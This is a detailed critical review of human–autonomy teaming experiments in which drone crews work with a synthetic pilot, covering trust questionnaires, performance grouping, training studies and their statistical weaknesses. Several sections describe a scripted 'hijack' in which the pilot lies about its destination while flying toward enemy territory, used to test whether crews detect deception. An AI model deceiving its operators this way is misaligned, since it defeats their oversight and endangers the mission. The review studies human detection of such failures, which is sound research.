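| Middle-performing | 7 | 22.5 | 1.4 |
| Low-performing | 7 | 36.5 | 1.1 |

The high-performing crews sent the most new messages, about twice as many as the middle group. But the low-performing crews came second, and their average did not differ significantly from the high-performing crews' average. The overall difference between groups had a p-value of 0.053. Lematta accepted results below 0.10 because the sample was small, but a higher threshold makes false positives more likely.

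Lematta suggests that the low-performing crews may have sent new messages that were irrelevant or badly timed, while the middle group concentrated on routine work, which can leave a team less able to cope with unexpected events. The first suggestion is reasonable, but the second fits the data less well, because the middle group overcame more failures than the low-performing group while trying fewer new messages.

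Counting new messages doesn't distinguish useful discoveries from failed attempts. A crew that solves a problem with its first new message adds one to its total, while a crew that tries six unsuccessful ideas adds six. Reading what happened after each new message would take longer, but it would show whether crews kept the ideas that worked.

### High, medium and low performers

Many comparisons from the ten-mission study depend on grouping teams by performance. McNeese and colleagues formed the groups from each team's mission score, target processing efficiency and number of failures overcome. They used k-means clustering, which sorts cases so that each lies close to the average of its group.

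McNeese and colleagues had to choose the number of groups themselves, because the method doesn't set it. They compared the variation left within the groups for different numbers of groups, and looked for the point where adding another group reduced it only slightly. The variation dropped sharply at two groups and more gently at three, so they chose three. Two would also have been defensible. The labels therefore describe a convenient division of these teams and may not correspond to three natural types of crew.

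The groups were defined partly by how many failures each crew overcame, so comparing their messages during failures is partly circular. A crew that recovered often would tend to push more messages while recovering, and would also be more likely to be placed in the high-performing group. The comparison of trust between groups is less affected, because the questionnaire answers were not used to form the groups.

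How serious the circularity is depends on how the researchers scaled the scores, which McNeese and colleagues do not mention. In Lematta's figures, the low and middle groups differ by 27 points in mission score, 69 points in target processing efficiency and only about three failures over the whole experiment. If the researchers used the raw scores, the failures would contribute less than 1% of the squared distance between these groups and would hardly have influenced which group each crew was placed in. If they first put all three scores on a common scale, the failures would count about as much as either of the others. Some circularity would remain even without the failure count, because the targets with failures also affect the other two scores.

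Two teams scored high but overcame few failures. Leaving them out made the groups more distinct, but they were probably the most useful teams for telling resilience from routine skill, because they could show how a crew that is fast and accurate in ordinary flight cannot cope when a display fails. A researcher interested in resilience would want to read their messages first.

In their later analysis of pushing and pulling information, the researchers describe the groups as the same ones, but they divide all 22 teams into eight high-performing, seven medium-performing and seven low-performing teams. Lematta's 19 teams form groups of five, seven and seven. If the groups are otherwise the same, all three excluded teams must have gone into the high-performing group. Two of its eight teams would then be ones that had overcome few failures. But Lematta says that one of the excluded teams had performed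 extremely badly, which would make it an odd addition to the best group. Either one of the descriptions is wrong or the researchers regrouped the teams.

Mission 1 had no failures, so the researchers could have made a cleaner comparison by using it to measure each crew's routine skill and then testing whether that skill predicted recovery in Missions 2 to 10. They could also have used each crew's actual score instead of dividing the 22 teams into three groups, which discards the differences within each group. One mission is a noisy baseline, especially when crews are still learning the simulator, but it would be independent of the failures. Lematta, Graham and colleagues later studied a similar question in *Resilience in Human–AI–Robot Teams*, looking for links between teamwork under normal conditions and adaptation to disruptions in three-person teams on simulated ground reconnaissance missions.

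## How trust changed

McNeese and colleagues report that crews' average trust in the pilot, on a five-point scale, fell from 4.09 after the first day to 3.54 by the end of the ten-mission study. They also conclude that low-performing crews trusted the pilot less than other crews did, but their figures give this little support.

### Three grounds for trust

McNeese and colleagues define trust as being confident in, and willing to act on, what someone else says, does and decides. They say such trust rests on ability, integrity and benevolence, which they take from a 1995 paper on organizations by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. Ability means having the skills for the task, and integrity means keeping to acceptable principles, such as honesty. Benevolence means having good intentions toward the person who trusts you, which in a team includes putting the shared goal first.

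The pilot's failures gave crews different reasons for distrust. A pilot that asks for the same altitude limit three times lacks ability but misleads nobody. In the hijack, the pilot flew competently but lied about where it was going, so the problem was its integrity. A navigator who considers the pilot clumsy but honest could give it the same overall rating as one who considers it skilled but deceitful, though the second navigator would probably be quicker to contact Intel.

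Trust calibration is the match between how much people trust an agent and how much trust it deserves. A fall in trust can therefore improve calibration, and some loss of trust was reasonable after nine mistakes and a hijack. But the pilot also handled about 10 of every 11 targets without a scripted mistake. Nobody has established what trust rating a pilot with that record deserves, so the average of 3.54 could mean that crews trusted it too much or too little.

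### Why reliance was hard to observe

Trust is an attitude, distinct from the act of relying on someone. *Exploring the Relationship between Anticipatory Pushing of Information and Teammate Trust* (Bhatti, 2021), a master's thesis on the training study, follows Mayer and colleagues in describing trust as a willingness to take a risk, which comes before actually taking it. A photographer who trusts the pilot to stay at 3,000 feet is willing to stop watching the altitude, and relies on the pilot by actually doing so.

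Researchers can easily measure reliance when people have an alternative to the machine, for example by counting how often drivers take over from an automated car. In the Arizona simulator, only the pilot could steer, so a photographer who no longer trusted it at all still had to ask it to climb. Cohen, Demir and colleagues point out in *The Dynamics of Trust and Verbal Anthropmorphism in Human-Autonomy Teaming* that people who work alongside a machine as its peers cannot veto all its decisions. They add that the usual measures, such as how often people accept a machine's advice, may not suit such teams.

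The amount of help a crew gave the pilot is not a good measure of trust. In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues found that navigators in the training study volunteered more information to the pilot once the failures began, even though trust in the pilot fell. They probably did so because the pilot needed more help.

Other behavior would reveal more. The researchers could have used eye tracking to count how often a photographer checked the altitude after the pilot had agreed to change it, and they could have timed how long each crew questioned the hijacked pilot before reporting it. Both measures would show how people acted on their doubts, though neither would measure trust alone, since a busy photographer also checks less often.

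### The questionnaire

Navigators and photographers answered 25 questions after Mission 4 and again after Mission 10. Some questions were about the pilot, some about the other participant, and a few about whether the pilot seemed human. McNeese and colleagues averaged each crew's two answers to each question.

The paper's methods section defines 1 as "strongly agree" and 5 as "strongly disagree", but its results section reverses the scale. If the methods section is right, the crews came to trust the pilot more, not less.

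The second version, in which 5 means strong agreement, is almost certainly right. One question asked whether participants would speak freely to their human partner about a problem that was partly their own fault. The three performance groups' average answers ranged from 3.81 to 4.60. If 5 meant strong disagreement, most of these volunteers would have been unwilling to talk freely about a simulator mistake with their partner across the partition, which is hard to believe.

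A harder problem is that some questions measure trust, such as whether one would let the pilot have complete control, and others measure distrust, such as whether one wishes to keep an eye on it. Researchers normally reverse the scores on the distrust questions before averaging, as Bhatti and colleagues did for four of the 18 questions in the training study. McNeese and colleagues don't mention doing this, and their main tests average over all 25 questions.

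### The fall between the two sessions

McNeese and colleagues report that trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 to 3.54 and "team trust" fell from 3.24 to 2.35. They don't explain which questions went into either measure. When they compare the pilot with the human partner, they list some positively worded questions separately. The pilot's averages on these lie between 2.30 and 3.21, well below both reported figures for trust in the pilot. Those figures may therefore come from only one or a few other questions.

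The fall in "team trust" is the larger of the two, but Demir and colleagues reanalyzed the same questionnaires and found no sign that the navigators and photographers had lost faith in each other. They used factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together, and kept two factors. The first, trust in the pilot, fell between the sessions (p = 0.033). The second, the two humans' willingness to be vulnerable with each other, for example by admitting mistakes, hardly changed (p = 0.887). Together the factors accounted for only about a third of the variation in the answers, so they summarize the questionnaire roughly.

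McNeese and colleagues describe the difference between sessions as significant at the 0.05 level, although their table gives a p-value of 0.051. That gap is trivial as evidence. It matters more that the test covered all 25 questions, including those that expressed distrust. If the researchers did not reverse the scores for those questions, a crew that lost trust would have given lower answers to some questions and higher answers to others, and the changes would have partly cancelled out. A lower average could also mean that people agreed less with everything by the end of a long day.

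The analysis by Demir and colleagues is more convincing because it separates the pilot from the human partner. Cohen and colleagues also found a difference between sessions, using seven of the questions (p = 0.047). But these three results come from the same 44 people, so they are not independent.

### Trust before the first failure

The crews first saw the questionnaire after they had faced three equipment failures and three pilot failures, so the average of 4.09 does not measure their starting level of trust. Someone whose trust collapsed in Mission 2 would have looked the same as someone who had never trusted the pilot.

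The training study had a better baseline because participants first answered the questionnaire after Mission 1, which had no failures. They answered it again after Mission 5. Bhatti's thesis gives average answers for 28 of the 30 crews. The table combines its figures for the three kinds of training, one of which was meant to affect trust.

| Whose trust in whom | After Mission 1 | After Mission 5 |
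|---|---|---|
| Navigator's trust in the pilot | 3.18 | 3.04 |
| Photographer's trust in the pilot | 3.30 | 2.93 |
| Navigator's trust in the photographer | 3.26 | 3.54 |
| Photographer's trust in the navigator | 3.54 | 3.58 |

Bhatti and colleagues conclude that trust in the pilot fell while trust between the humans tended to rise. In one sentence of their results, they write that the navigators trusted the photographers less after the failures, but this contradicts both their own summary and the figures in the thesis, so it is presumably an error.

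Trust in the pilot fell modestly, by about a quarter of a point on average, while trust in human partners rose. Tiredness or boredom with the questionnaire would probably have lowered both ratings, so something about the pilot in particular seems to have disappointed people.

The failures may not have caused the drop in trust. Cohen and colleagues describe a theory that people start with generous expectations of an unfamiliar machine, then base their trust more on how it behaves in particular situations. The simulated pilot was a limited teammate even when nothing was wrong, so some participants might have trusted it less even after five missions without failures. Without crews that faced no failures for comparison, the researchers can't tell how much trust would have fallen anyway.

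### Photographers and navigators

Cohen and colleagues analyzed responses to the statement "I trusted the synthetic pilot" separately. In the ten-mission study, photographers initially agreed with it more than navigators did. The photographers' agreement then fell (p = 0.048), while the navigators' showed no clear change. Cohen and colleagues suggest that photographers had more chance to learn about the pilot's weaknesses because they negotiated with it, whereas navigators mostly sent it information.

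The difference between the roles may not exist, though this explanation for it is sensible. A significant change in one group but not in the other does not prove that the two groups changed by different amounts. When Cohen and colleagues tested that directly across their seven questions, they found no significant difference (p = 0.700) and no clear evidence that the roles changed differently on particular questions (p = 0.303). Demir and colleagues also found no difference between the roles in overall trust in the pilot.

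The training study shows the same pattern, as trust fell by 0.36 for photographers and 0.14 for navigators. I would treat the idea as plausible but not established.

 

### The pilot and the human partner

Participants trusted each other more than they trusted the pilot. McNeese and colleagues list five questions on which the two ratings differed significantly. A rating of 5 meant strong agreement.

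| Question, in brief | About the pilot | About the human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Would allow no influence over important issues | 3.56 | 2.99 |
| Would give complete control over own task | 2.30 | 2.91 |
| Wishes for a good way to keep an eye on the teammate | 4.18 | 3.30 |
| Would hand over a critical task without monitoring it | 2.67 | 3.63 |
| Would give the benefit of the doubt about motives | 3.21 | 3.76 |

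All five differences favor the human partner, by roughly half a point to one point. The wish to "keep an eye on" the pilot was especially strong. That wish fits the task, because a photographer who didn't watch the aircraft could miss an early departure.

Because the script made only the pilot fail, these answers don't show that people generally trust humans more than machines. A fair comparison would need a supposed human who made the same mistakes. In the belief study, which came closer to this, crews who thought their human pilot was a machine rated it more favorably than the other crews did.

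### Whether low-performing crews trusted the pilot less

McNeese and colleagues state in their summary that low-performing crews trusted the pilot less than medium- and high-performing crews did. *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2021), a journal article on the experiment, repeats the claim.

The 2019 paper reports no significant overall difference between the three groups (p = 0.715), but the test averaged over all 25 questions, which weakens this evidence against the claim. If answers to the distrustful questions weren't reverse-scored, a crew with little trust would have scored low on some questions and high on others, and could have had an ordinary average. A second test found that the pattern of answers across questions differed between groups (p = 0.002), but it doesn't show which questions differed or whether they concerned the pilot.

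The claim therefore rests on comparisons of single questions. McNeese and colleagues list six questions on which groups differed, and only one is about the pilot. It asked whether participants would tell the pilot about their own mistakes. Low-performing crews averaged 3.31, medium-performing crews 4.35 and high-performing crews 3.79. Only the difference between the low and medium groups is marked as significant in the table. The high-performing crews averaged about half a point more than the low-performing crews, a difference about as large as its uncertainty.

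The question is also worded strangely. It begins with telling the pilot about mistakes and ends with "even if I could not monitor its actions", which fits better in the question about handing over a critical task. The researchers may have mixed up two questions when they prepared the table, in which case a reader can't tell which one produced the result. Even if the printed wording is correct, telling a pilot about one's mistakes is an indirect sign of trusting it to fly.

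Chance could also explain some of the differences McNeese and colleagues found. With 25 questions and three pairs of groups, 75 comparisons are possible, and about four would have p-values below 0.05 even if the groups did not differ at all. Their method doesn't correct for this. Some of the differences are probably real, but a single one of moderate size is weak support for a main finding.

The paper gives more reason to think that low-performing crews distrusted each other than that they distrusted the pilot. Low-performing crews averaged 4.00 on the wish to keep an eye on their human partner, compared with 3.40 for medium-performing crews and 2.50 for high-performing crews. The 1.5-point gap between the low and high groups is about four times its standard error. Low-performing crews were also less willing than high-performing crews to tell their partner about mistakes that could damage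 their reputation (3.50 against 4.33).

McNeese and colleagues also report that high-performing crews enjoyed working with the pilot less after the second session (3.19 to 2.55) and felt less as if they were talking to a real person (2.76 to 2.34). They present the second change as unique to these crews, but they found no evidence that the groups' answers to particular questions changed differently over time (p = 0.587).

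### What could have caused the fall

Between the two questionnaires, each crew faced six equipment failures, six pilot failures and the hijack. Any of these could have lowered trust in the pilot, and so could the week or two between sessions. The hijack makes the questionnaires especially hard to compare because it came shortly before the second one. In 13 crews, the pilot had just flown toward enemy territory without anybody reporting it.

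Demir and colleagues write that the loss of trust was possibly related to the pilot's failures rather than the equipment's. This is a reasonable guess, since a blank display is not the pilot's fault. Cohen and colleagues later cite the same analysis as reporting that the decline was related to pilot failures alone. The analysis does not establish this, because every crew experienced both kinds of failure equally often.

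An extra questionnaire after Mission 9 would have separated the effect of the hijack from that of most earlier failures with little extra work. To separate the other causes, the researchers would have needed some crews with only equipment failures, some with only pilot failures and some with neither. They could still use the existing data to compare the 13 crews that missed the hijack with the nine that stopped it. If both groups lost about the same amount of trust, the outcome of the hijack probably mattered little, though the pilot's lies could still have lowered trust in both groups.

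### Trust and performance

Even a reliable link between trust and performance would not show which caused the other. McNeese and colleagues write in one place that low trust causes performance problems, but elsewhere they correctly call the direction of causation an open question.

Low trust could harm performance directly. A photographer who doubts the pilot may repeat every request and wait to see the altitude change before preparing the camera, which wastes seconds inside the target's radius. Poor performance could just as plausibly lower trust. Members of a crew that was doing badly knew it from the scores on their screens and may have blamed their teammates. This would explain why low-performing crews were suspicious of their human partners as well.

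The pilot's mistakes could also have lowered both performance and trust. This plausibly explains the fall over time, but it explains differences between crews less well, because the script gave every crew the same failures. Something about the crew is more likely to be the common cause of those differences. For example, a navigator who writes confusing messages will have more trouble correcting the pilot and may also trust it less.

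Because participants answered questionnaires after Mission 4, it is possible to test whether low trust harms performance. If it does, crews with less trust at that point should do worse in Missions 5 to 10 than crews with more trust that did equally well in Missions 1 to 4. With 22 crews the result would be imprecise, but this test would be better than comparing trust with performance averaged over the whole experiment, much of which came before the participants gave their answers.

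To test whether trust affects scores, researchers could tell half of the crews that the pilot has an excellent record and the other half that it often makes mistakes, while using the same script for both. To test the reverse, they could show randomly chosen crews a flattering or unflattering comparison with other teams and see whether their trust changed. If neither change had much effect, but replacing the faulty pilot with a better one raised both trust and scores, the pilot would be the likely common cause.

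### Moderate trust and recovery

Demir and colleagues found that crews whose members had moderate trust in the pilot recovered from its failures most often. This fits the idea of calibration. People with too much trust may assume the pilot is right to leave a target early, while people with too little may give up on correcting it. Trust in the pilot had no clear relationship with recovery from equipment failures.

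The relationship was weak, with the statistical model explaining 12% of the variation in recovery from pilot failures. Demir and colleagues also treated their 84 sets of answers as independent, which overstates the strength of the evidence, because each crew contributed up to four sets (two people, each answering twice) and both members had the same recovery score in a session. Participants answered after each session's failures, so their moderate trust may have resulted from dealing successfully with a faulty pilot.

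Demir and colleagues also compared trust with each crew's pattern of messages. Trust was higher when the three members' minute-by-minute pattern of writing or staying silent recurred more often, which the researchers interpret as closer interaction. But crews with more recurrence recovered less well from pilot failures. Crews with very stable patterns trusted the pilot less and recovered from its failures more often. The researchers suggest that these crews kept writing to the pilot until it corrected its mistake, and lost trust in it as they did so.

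This explanation is appealing because the crews that work hardest to correct a pilot also see its limitations most clearly. Demir and colleagues make the stronger claim that message patterns can serve as an objective measure of trust, but their model explained only 16% of the variation in trust, far too little to judge how much any particular crew trusts its pilot.

### Calling the pilot "he" or "it"

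Cohen and colleagues also tracked human-like and object-like language in messages from mission to mission to learn about trust. The two experimenters who coded the language agreed well on object-like language (a kappa of 0.738, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) and less well on human-like language (0.512).

Object-like language increased from Mission 1 to Mission 4 and again by Mission 10. Human-like language was less common in Missions 8 and 9 than in Mission 2, then rose sharply in Mission 10. Cohen and colleagues link the decline in human-like language to the loss of trust and the crews' decreasing success with pilot failures. They propose that an agent could monitor such language and respond to a loss of trust by explaining itself or apologizing.

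The changes in language are uncertain because none of the overall tests was significant. Ten missions form 45 pairs, which makes 90 comparisons across the two kinds of language. About four or five of these would be significant at the 0.05 level by chance, and Cohen and colleagues report seven.

Human-like language is also a doubtful sign of trust because it rose in Mission 10, during the hijack, when crews had more reason than ever to distrust the pilot. The researchers counted "please" as human-like, but a photographer who writes "please turn around" to a pilot heading for enemy territory is not expressing confidence in it. Object-like language looks more promising because the experimenters agreed more when coding it and it rose as trust fell. However, each person rated their trust only twice, which is too few ratings to check whether the two changed together.

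Bhatti tested whether sending information unasked could serve as a measure of trust between the human partners. In the training study, the number of such messages from navigators to photographers had almost no correlation with the photographers' trust in them, either before the failures (r = −0.018) or after (r = 0.056). A more complicated model showed a positive relationship after the failures began, and Bhatti took this as support for the idea. However, the measure is not ready for use, because the relationship appeared in only one of two analyses of 28 crews. The scripted pilot sent no unrequested information, so Bhatti could not test whether sending it would have made people trust the pilot more.

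### Measuring trust every 45 seconds

Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) measured trust far more often than the ten-mission study, in which each person gave two ratings. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, 12 people worked with a simulated system that searched satellite data for troop movements. Every 45 seconds, the task paused and participants moved a slider to rate how much they trusted the system. Each person gave 192 ratings over four sessions.

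Participants could look at the data behind each of the system's conclusions and click to agree or disagree, so the researchers could observe reliance as well as stated trust. To vary how much trust the system deserved, the researchers made it right 67% of the time in some sessions and 84% in others. Participants did not know which version they had.

Rindfuss and colleagues then built a statistical model to predict the ratings from heartbeat, breathing, skin response, brain activity, eye movements and clicks, along with surveys of each person's background. They tested it on trials they hadn't used to fit it. The model's squared errors were about 64% smaller than if it had always predicted the average rating, and its typical error was about 13% of the scale.

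This is a good result, but the model may have achieved it partly by identifying individual participants. Some people gave consistently high or low ratings, and with only 12 people, background surveys can help a model tell them apart. The candidate predictors also included participants' ratings after each trial of how much they had relied on the system, which are another questionnaire answer rather than a physical signal. Rindfuss and colleagues have not yet tested the model on new people, which they would need to do before using it on a drone crew.

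The Arizona researchers also recorded heartbeat and brain activity, but they had almost nothing to match the recordings to because they collected only two trust ratings per person. A rating every 45 seconds would interrupt each mission more than 50 times, too often for a crew trying to photograph moving targets on a schedule. Asking one question after each target would interrupt it only 11 or 12 times, and could show whether trust dropped after the pilot's mistake at one target but not after the display failure at another.

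*Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) raises the concern that existing surveys, developed for human teams or for automation, may miss what is specific to teams that combine people and agents. Cohen and colleagues warn that repeated questions can affect the results. Someone who has to rate the pilot after every target may start looking for reasons to distrust it, and might then notice a hijack sooner. Researchers could check for this by asking some crews for ratings after every target and others only at the end, then comparing how many in each group stopped the hijack.

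## Whether training prepared crews for failure

After the ten-mission study, the Arizona researchers tested whether small changes to a crew's training would help it recover from failures. One kind of training, designed for equipment failures, helped crews deal with the pilot's mistakes. The kind they designed for the pilot's mistakes seemed to protect trust in the pilot but did not help crews recover.

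### Two ideas from six crews

Johnson and colleagues compared the three most effective and three least effective crews of the ten-mission study. They suggested teaching crews to share information before a teammate has to ask for it, and to expect the pilot to make mistakes but keep working with it. They thought the second would require well-calibrated trust.

Demir, McNeese and colleagues similarly concluded from trial runs of two failures that people need training in how to interact with their teammates as well as in their own roles (*Effective Team Interaction for Adaptive Training and Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, 2019).

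The researchers chose the six crews partly by how many failures they had overcome, and the script rewarded persistence, so the best crews were likely to look persistent. Only a new experiment could show whether teaching these habits would help other crews.

### Three versions of the training

The researchers recruited 60 people aged 18 to 33, nearly all men, and formed 30 crews. Ten crews received each version of the training. All the crews had half an hour of slides and a 40-minute practice mission with a researcher guiding them, then flew five missions the same day.

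| Training | Slides | Practice mission |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Controls, roles and the routine for photographing a target, plus filler | The pilot followed the standard script |
| Coordination | Also explained what information each teammate had, and encouraged participants to pass it on | The pilot sent or requested information after 20 seconds instead of 60 |
| Calibration | Also described the pilot as "still in development", prone to mistakes and in need of persistence | The pilot answered late, and a researcher told participants to send the message again because it might be malfunctioning |

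Coordination training grew out of the programmed-pilot study, in which the expert pilot's crews communicated better than the others. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to entrainment, in which people who work together pick up the timing and content of each other's communication. In the practice mission, the pilot asked for the H-area limits if the navigator had not sent them within 20 seconds. The researchers hoped the navigator would learn to send them sooner and keep doing so in the real missions, when the pilot went back to waiting a minute before asking.

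Johnson and colleagues chose this method over perturbation training, in which trainers disrupt a team's usual routine during practice so that it has to find other ways to coordinate. Perturbation training had already prepared all-human teams for new conditions similar to the equipment failures, but the researchers wanted to know how much they could teach through the agent's own behavior.

### Predictions and results

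Johnson and colleagues predicted that coordination training would help with automation failures and calibration training with autonomy failures. They also expected coordination training to speed up work at the targets and raise the anticipation ratio, which is the number of times a crew pushed information divided by the number of times it pulled information.

| Outcome | Coordination training compared with control | Calibration training compared with control |
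|---|---|---|
| Automation failures overcome | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Autonomy failures overcome | More (p = 0.024) | No improvement |
| Target processing efficiency | Higher (p = 0.007) | No clear difference (p = 0.173) |
| Anticipation ratio | Higher (p = 0.030) | No clear difference (p = 0.517) |
| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" after Mission 5 | No clear difference (p = 0.164) | Higher (p = 0.002) |
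| Eight questions about trust in the pilot | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Both predictions about recovery were wrong. All three groups had about the same success with automation failures (p = 0.853 for the overall difference), and the improvement with autonomy failures came from a different kind of training than predicted.

Communication changed as predicted. In an earlier report on the experiment, *Training and Verbal Communications in Human-Autonomy Teaming under Degraded Conditions*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2020) found that crews with coordination training shared ("pushed") information more often, while all three groups asked for ("pulled") it equally often, so the higher ratio came from more sharing. The 2020 report adds that the effect appeared to fade over time. The later article describes the effects of both kinds of training as lasting, but the experiment took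 about seven hours, so nobody knows whether they would persist until the next day.

The researchers attribute the results of coordination training to entrainment, which they contrast with coaching by explicit instruction. But the slides had also explicitly encouraged these crews to share essential information. Either the slides or the fast pilot alone might have produced the whole effect. Adding one group with only the slides and another with only the fast pilot would have separated these explanations.

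### Why early sharing helped with the pilot's mistakes

A crew can fix a misunderstanding by resending the same messages it sends in normal flight. Coordination training made crews quicker to send these messages. A navigator who resends the altitude limit within 20 seconds of each question can make many more attempts in seven minutes than one who takes a minute each time.

Equipment failures required crews to send less familiar messages, such as relayed requests when the message link broke. Johnson and colleagues suggest that coordination training improved a narrow routine but gave crews no experience of departing from it, so the trained crews were no better prepared for a new problem than the other crews.

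This explanation fits the broken link well. It fits the failure of the pilot's display less well, because the pilot asked for the missing numbers, and a crew used to sending information quickly should have had an advantage. The slides had also told these crews which information each teammate could see. But with only ten crews per group, an advantage in one of the four equipment failures could easily go unnoticed.

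Perturbation training would be an obvious next step for equipment failures. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research needs, describes it as sometimes more effective than cross-training, in which team members learn each other's jobs. The committee also found that no method of team training is universally accepted, and recommended experimenting with many kinds for teams that include AI. In the Arizona simulator, a trainer could cut one message link for a few minutes during practice, then test the crew on a blank display. Because the crew would not have practiced that failure, the test would show whether it had learned to adapt or had only memorized a solution.

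### Trust that held up without better recovery

After Mission 5, crews given calibration training agreed more strongly that they had trusted the pilot than crews given the other two kinds. The calibration crews' answers had stayed about the same since Mission 1. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the warning in calibration training lowered crews' expectations, so the pilot's mistakes disappointed them less.

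That is plausible, but the groups differed clearly only at the end. If the warning had lowered expectations, the crews that heard it might have started with less trust, but Johnson and colleagues report no such difference after Mission 1. They did not ask about trust before the training. The warning may also have changed how people understood the question. Someone who has heard that the pilot is unfinished may agree with "I trusted the pilot", meaning that they trusted it as much as one can trust a prototype.

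The longer questionnaire, which covered the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence, showed no clear effect of training on how trust changed (p = 0.214). Johnson and colleagues suggest that calibration training changed people's overall impression of the pilot but had little effect on their view of these qualities. Alternatively, the result for the single question may be partly due to chance.

Even if trust did hold up, it was not necessarily better calibrated. The pilot deserved the same trust in every group because it followed the same script. In Missions 2 to 5 it had four scripted faults, including the hijack, across up to 48 targets. The control crews may have lost too much trust over these faults, or the warned crews may have lost too little. The questionnaire can't show which group's trust was closer to the right level.

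Calibration is also about when people trust an agent. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes it as trust and reliance following the agent's actual capability under the conditions that people meet, which a single high or low rating doesn't capture. For example, a photographer with well-calibrated trust and one who trusts the pilot blindly could both rate the pilot 4 out of 5. The photographer with well-calibrated trust would normally prepare the camera while the pilot climbed to 3,000 feet for H-area, checking the altitude occasionally. If the aircraft leveled off at 2,000 feet, this photographer would resend the request. If the distance to H-area kept growing while the pilot reported that it was on its way, the photographer would stop believing the pilot and alert the navigator.

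Johnson and colleagues reasonably argue that trust and recovery diverged because crews had no alternative to the pilot, however little they trusted it. The hijack was an exception because crews could report it to Intel, so well-calibrated trust should have helped them. Where people can take over the controls or use another system, trust affects which option they choose, so calibrating it should matter more.

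The researchers add that calibration training may have helped crews recognize a mistake without teaching them to communicate well enough to fix it. Coordination training had the opposite effect. Crews who received it reported lower trust at the end than the warned crews, yet they overcame more pilot failures than the control crews, perhaps because they had learned to get information to the pilot quickly whatever they thought of it.

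### What the autonomy result includes

The improvement with autonomy failures appears to include the hijack as well as the two misunderstandings, judging by the number of missions in the statistical test. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because at least one of the printed figures is probably wrong. The test for automation failures has one more degree of freedom than its four missions should give.

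If the hijack is included, each group of ten crews had 30 chances to overcome an autonomy failure. The invented figures below show two ways coordination crews could have succeeded 25 times and control crews 17 times. A simple test that treats every attempt as independent gives p = 0.024 for these totals, the same as the published result.

| Invented scenario | Training | Misunderstandings overcome | Hijacks stopped | Total |
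|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training helps only with misunderstandings | Coordination | 19 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 25 of 30 |
| | Control | 11 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 17 of 30 |
| Training helps mostly with the hijack | Coordination | 16 of 20 | 9 of 10 | 25 of 30 |
| | Control | 14 of 20 | 3 of 10 | 17 of 30 |

The first scenario seems more likely. Coordination training made crews faster at sending the pilot correct information, which helps when the pilot has misunderstood something but doesn't help when the pilot is lying. In the 2020 report, Johnson and colleagues describe the improvement as one in "failures attributed to the autonomous agent's cognitive capacities", which sounds more like misunderstandings than a cyberattack. However, a photographer who is used to sharing information might tell the navigator sooner that the distance is growing. The combined result is therefore not evidence that training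 protects crews against deception, but it doesn't rule that out.

Grimm and colleagues studied how quickly the same crews reorganized after failures. They analyzed the hijack separately, but compared the three kinds of training only for the ordinary automation and autonomy failures. Among crews with calibration training, those whose messages reorganized sooner overcame more automation failures (correlations of about −0.67). Among crews with coordination training, those whose messages reorganized later during automation failures had higher mission scores (correlations of about 0.6), the opposite of what the researchers expected. They write that the direction of such effects is "hard to predict".

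Grimm and colleagues nevertheless suggest that crews with coordination training were more resilient, because their speed correlated with their performance for both kinds of failure. This doesn't follow, because a correlation within a group shows whether its faster crews did better than its slower ones, not whether the group as a whole did well. If training made every crew recover quickly, there would be little difference in speed to produce a correlation.

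### Ten crews in each group

Johnson and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed 27 crews for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, and recruited 30. That calculation assumed an analysis of all five missions from each crew. A simple comparison of averages between two groups of ten would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large by the usual standards of psychology. They acknowledge that the study may have had low power for some effects. Calibration training could therefore have given crews a useful advantage in recovery that the experiment did not detect.

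The analysis of target processing efficiency has the opposite problem. It treats the targets as more than 900 separate results, although the researchers assigned training to only 30 crews. A fast crew tends to be fast at every target, so the results are less certain than the published p-values imply.

The researchers compared pairs of groups with Fisher's least significant difference, which doesn't correct for the number of comparisons. As they note, this is legitimate with exactly three groups and a significant overall test. But the method also doesn't correct for the number of outcomes. If training had no effect on any of the six outcomes in the results table, and these were independent, there would still be about a 26% chance that at least one test would be significant at the 0.05 level.

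A Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, would lower it to 0.0083. Only the overall effect of training on how answers to the single trust question changed would remain significant (p = 0.005). The overall results for autonomy failures (p = 0.036), target processing efficiency (p = 0.041) and the anticipation ratio (p = 0.016) would not.

Four significant results out of six are still more than chance would normally produce, and three of the four favor coordination training, so the training probably helped in some way. The effect on autonomy failures is the least certain of these findings, because the researchers had predicted an effect on automation failures instead. It would need to be replicated with new crews before anyone built a training program around it.

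### Later training studies

In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) tested training in a setting where people did not have to rely on an agent. Each of the 60 participants flew one aircraft in a simulated search for hostile targets while a rule-based agent flew another. Participants could let the agent choose what to do, set its priorities, or take over and send it to a particular point.

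Twenty participants read a six-page description of how the agent made decisions and what it was good at. Another 20 flew a practice round with it, and the last 20 did neither. Then everyone flew four rounds of four minutes. Average scores were almost the same, at 1,287 for those who read the description, 1,295 for those who practiced and 1,275 for those who did neither.

The training did change how people used the agent. The agent's aircraft could survive more damage, so it made sense to send it to identify enemy weapons, which required flying within their range. Both trained groups started doing this sooner than the untrained group. Participants who had read the description tended to leave all the dangerous work to the agent, which gave them steady scores but kept many of them from the highest ones. Those who had practiced were more willing to let the agent make its own decisions. Some of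 the others avoided that mode because they didn't understand it.

These results suggest that people learn different things from reading about an agent than from practicing with it. The same may be true of the slides and practice missions in Arizona. Eight of the people who read the description said they needed a round or two before they could use what they had learned. A short warning on a slide might also take time to become useful, although the Arizona crews had a practice mission and a full mission before their first failure.

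The agent in Bowers and colleagues' experiment worked as designed, so they can't say whether knowing it better helps people when it fails. Their software is public, so another laboratory could make the agent ignore a command in the final round and measure how soon each group takes over. This would directly test the idea that calibrated trust matters more when people have a choice.

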